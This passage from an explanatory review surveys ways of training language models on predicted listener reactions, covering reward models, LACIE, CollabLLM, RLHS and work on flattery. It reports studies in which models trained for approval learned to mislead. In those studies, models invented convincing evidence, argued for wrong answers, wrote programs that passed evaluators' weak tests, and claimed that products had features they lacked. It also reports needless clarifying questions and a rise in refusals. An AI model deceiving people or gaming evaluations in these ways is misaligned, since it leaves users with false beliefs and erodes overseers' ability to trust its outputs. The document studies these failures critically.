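Without the penalty, the optimal model always gives reply C. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Researchers have observed milder forms in translation, summarising and story writing, where models trained on reward alone became less fluent and less varied.

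The equivalence holds for any reward with an upper limit, even one that only counts words, because such a reward can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and called a listener's probability. The derivation therefore shows how training combines a base speaker with a scorer, but whether the scorer predicts understanding depends on what people judged and how they judged it.

Nguyen names two limits of reward models in this role. The first is that a reward model supplies only part of a full listener model. If the full model is a table with a row for each meaning and a column for each utterance, a reward model supplies only the row for the intended meaning. In the owl example, it could score the hat sentence at one half, but it couldn't show that the other half of the probability goes to the distractor. Likewise, a score of 6 out of 10 for a summary doesn't show whether the summary is too long or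 unfaithful to the text. The second limit is that a reward model predicts a person's immediate judgement, not what happens when that person acts on the advice.

A single reward model also has to average over differences between raters' judgements. Korbak and colleagues cite two large RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

### Rewarding hints that lead to the intended action

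A reward can also come from predicting what the listener will do. In *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to play the game master in Dungeons and Dragons, a role-playing game in which the master narrates a story and guides the players through it. A master who wants the players to discover hidden goblins might say "You notice some movements in the bushes". If the hint works, a player responds with a perception check, a dice roll that decides whether their character spots anything.

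The researchers built about 47,000 dialogues from games played on a web forum, and trained a player model to predict the next check from the conversation and the master's words. The model was right about 71% of the time, close to the accuracy of about 76% that people achieved on the same task. Players evidently also act on information that isn't in the text.

During training, the master received a statement of intent and wrote a hint. A second program translated the intent into one of 23 kinds of check. The reward was 1 if the player model predicted that check and 0 otherwise.

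With this reward, the master produced 40% more hints that led to the intended action than the version without it, despite having only a quarter as many parameters. It also produced up to 3.5 times as many responses that were fluent, fitted the story and achieved their purpose. Fluency alone fell, which may be due to the smaller network or to the training. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a KL penalty, a remedy that also follows from the Bayesian analysis.

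The test used crowdworkers instead of live players. They read each hint and wrote down the check they thought a player would make, so the results show that people's predictions agreed with the player model's. The reward also doesn't depend on how a hint works. "Make a persuasion check" is an order, while a remark that the guards look shaken leaves the player to draw a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues did not distinguish the two in training, and an order is an easy way to earn the reward.

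### Rewarding answers that people believe only when they are right

Listeners should believe a question-answering model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains models toward this goal by simulating a listener who doesn't know the answer and has to judge by how confident the speaker sounds. The speaker can convey confidence explicitly ("I am 100% confident") or implicitly, for example through an authoritative tone or, when the question is about a film, an invented memory of seeing it.

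The training data came from 10,000 trivia questions:

1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, wrote ten responses to each question.
2. A program compared each answer with the correct one and then blanked it out of the response. Without this step, the listener tended to rely on its own knowledge, even when told to ignore it.
3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, gave a probability of accepting each response. Probabilities above the median, 0.66, counted as acceptance.
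4. The researchers formed about 14,000 pairs in which one response had a better outcome than the other.

Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked equally highest. Right answers that it rejected ranked lower, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked lowest. The speaker then learned from pairs of responses by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other.

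Training with the simulated listener raised the AUC for how well that listener separated Mistral-7B's right answers from its wrong ones from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.58, so most of the gain came from including the listener. Across the original versions of three models, the AUC rose by an average of 20.7 points, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose by 18 percentage points. But Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from 1%, and the simulated listener accepted fewer of its right answers.

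In the test with people, five annotators played a trivia game in which the answers supposedly came from a teammate. The researchers dropped the questions whose answers the annotators knew. The remaining counts were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

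People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The model gave 37 right answers both times, so people had become better at telling which answers to trust, rather than the model becoming more knowledgeable. Some of the 24 rejected answers may have been admissions of ignorance, which are useful to a listener but require no skill in conveying degrees of confidence. Five annotators are also too few to show how widely the effect holds.

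The training carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% after training on correctness alone. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. One side effect was rudeness, which the simulated listener was not set up to penalize. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model answered correctly, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh".

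The listener in *LACIE* decides only whether to believe a single answer. In 2025, one project simulated the rest of the conversation, and another simulated the result of acting on the model's advice.

### Scoring replies by simulated later turns

A clarifying question looks unhelpful if a judge sees only that one reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore scored a reply by how the conversation might continue. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a particular goal and produced several possible continuations $f$ of the conversation $x$ after the reply $u$. The score is the average

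$$m(u)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R_{\text{task}}-\min(\lambda n,1)+R_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures whether the conversation achieved the user's goal, for example by comparing the final solution with a reference. The middle term penalizes the number of tokens $n$ that the user has to read and write, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

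In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately but makes arbitrary choices, such as removing common words. The other asks which options the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The score based on later turns was clearly higher for the question.

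The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on such scores. The next table compares the final version with the same model given only a prompt to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini again simulated the user.

| Task | Measure of success | Prompt only | Trained | Engagement, prompt only | Engagement, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | BLEU | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62 | 92 |
| Writing code | Tests passed | 11.0% | 13.0% | 34 | 52 |
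| Solving maths problems | Accuracy | 12.5% | 16.5% | 46 | 60 |

The paper's headline 18.5% gain in task performance is relative, and the absolute improvements are two to four points. Engagement rose much more, but a language model's rating of engagement was also part of the training reward.

On a different data set of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

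Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model. They rated their documents very good in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the original. Because participants judged their own documents, the study doesn't show whether other readers would find the writing better.

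How much such training helps people can depend on who plays the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in their simulated users. Some simulators were a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. Two language models that knew the simulated user's goal scored each conversation. The researchers tested the results on WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each:

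| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Prompted | 53.6% |
| Prompted, with a real first message | 56.6% |
| Prompted, with a persona | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% |

In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a prompted user model did no better than the original assistant, winning 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2 points). The assistant trained with a fine-tuned user model won 58.1% of comparisons against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted model. On WildBench, using a larger prompted user model made no clear difference, while using a larger fine-tuned one produced a better assistant.

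Realism therefore mattered here, although it poorly predicted how well simulated users ranked search systems. One reason may be that Suh and colleagues used simulated users to determine which conversations the assistant practised on, and separate judges to do the scoring. The advantage was largest in creative writing and absent in maths and coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves. The prompted user in *CollabLLM* led to an assistant that people preferred, so prompting can be enough in some settings. The two studies differ in tasks, rewards and models, any of which could explain the different outcomes.

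### When a reward for approval makes errors more convincing

The main objection to training on predicted reactions is that people may approve of an utterance that leaves them with a false belief. A more accurate listener model does not solve this problem if it predicts approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the objection on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Bonuses encouraged both groups to be accurate.

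The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Because evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right. The other results were:

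| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since readers used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the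 original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

The programming reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts well. It correlated with them at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49). The reward also predicted the evaluators' mistakes, and the language model learned to exploit those mistakes during training.

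When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward's target was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself.

The semantic drift in earlier experiments was easy to spot because it produced strings of unrelated tokens that meant nothing to people. Here the outputs remained fluent and persuaded people who had played no part in training. A test with held-out human listeners would therefore miss the problem if it measured only their approval. To detect the problem, the test has to compare the listeners' beliefs with the facts.

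### Ratings after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the problem to when people give their ratings. Someone who rates advice straight after hearing it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes the guess. Let $a$ be what the person does after hearing $u$, and $U(a,s)$ the value of doing so if the facts are $s$. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

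$$\text{immediate: }\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s\mid u,\,\text{listener})}[U(a,s)]\qquad\text{after the outcome: }\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s\mid\text{world})}[U(a,s)]$$

The words can change what the person does in both cases, but only in the first case do they also change the facts the person uses to judge it.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot says the television has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure that it does, buying it seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The truth would lead to no purchase, worth 0, so a shopper rating the chatbot immediately would rate the lie higher. After unpacking the television, the shopper would find that the lie was worth −1.

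Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. A chatbot advised a simulated customer about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The customer bought one or none, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and only then compared the service with the service in another conversation. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Another chatbot learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave before the outcome. The researchers call this second method RLHF, although language models supplied the feedback in both methods.

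When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and true value both rose.

In the test with people, 200 participants shopped in ten scenarios, half with each chatbot. Their utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

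| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer would have no reason to prefer either chatbot based on the first row. Everything that mattered to the customers appeared only after they had decided.

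Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot then gains nothing by distorting people's expectations. It could still gain by steering people towards products that the simulation overrates, just as a speaker that ranks many candidates tends to pick those that its listener model overrates. The shopping task has a single requirement that is easy to check, whereas the effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear and have many other causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex settings will need more elaborate simulations.

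### Measuring how models weigh informing against pleasing

Pragmatic models can also help to find out which reactions a trained model's words seem designed to produce. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, used an RSA model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion on a cake, a poem or another creation, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The speaker then picks one of eight phrases: four descriptive words and their negations. The utility of a phrase $u$ when the true rating is $s$ is

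$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}\log P_{L_1}(s\mid u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{L_1}[V(s)\mid u]+\omega_{\text{pre}}\log P_{L_1}(\phi\mid u)$$

The first term rewards phrases that reveal the true rating, and the second rewards phrases that lead the listener to believe the rating is high. The third concerns the speaker's image, where $\phi$ runs from 0 (wanting to seem kind) to 1 (wanting to seem informative). People who try to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to say that it was "not amazing". The researchers inferred the weights that best explained the phrases language models chose.

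The first comparison was of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, $\phi$ was about 0.2 higher, so the models' choices looked more like those of a speaker who wants to seem informative. A larger reasoning budget made no further difference. Some comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the increase.

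They also tracked two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, during preference training. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Training on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness led to a higher weight on pleasing than training on a synthetic instruction-following data set, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training algorithm.

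Murthy and colleagues suggest that flattery would appear as a high weight on seeming kind and a low weight on informing. They found no clear case among the models they tested, but they had not yet applied the method to a model known to flatter, so the negative result is weak evidence. How a model chooses among eight phrases may also be a poor guide to its long replies, where it can flatter by leaving things out.

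### Which reactions to reward

In a reference game, it is safe to reward the speaker when the listener picks the target, because the speaker's words can't change which object is the target, and a listener who picks it has understood. Rewarding the listener's approval or belief is not safe in this way, because a speaker can get either by saying something false.

The successful examples compare the listener's reaction with a fact outside the speaker's control. The reward in *LACIE* depends on whether the listener believed a right answer or a wrong one, and the reward in *RLHS* depends on whether the purchase met the customer's need. *CollabLLM* bases one part of its reward on a check of the final solution, but its engagement score isn't compared with any such fact. For open-ended requests without a reference answer, the closest substitute is probably what people report after using the advice,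 such as whether the repair held or whether they would make the same choice again.

The designer also has to decide how to weigh different mistakes. In the trivia test, training prevented 15 false beliefs but led to one additional rejection of a right answer. That is a net benefit unless rejecting a right answer is more than 15 times as harmful as accepting a wrong one, as it might be in an emergency, where doubting a warning can be fatal.

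Finally, the reward has to reflect the listener's goal as well as the speaker's. Players agree to let the game master guide them when they join a game, so rewarding hints that produce the intended action seems harmless. A shop could use the same method to reward sentences that lead customers to buy. Even if its listener model predicted purchases perfectly, the customers would be no better informed.
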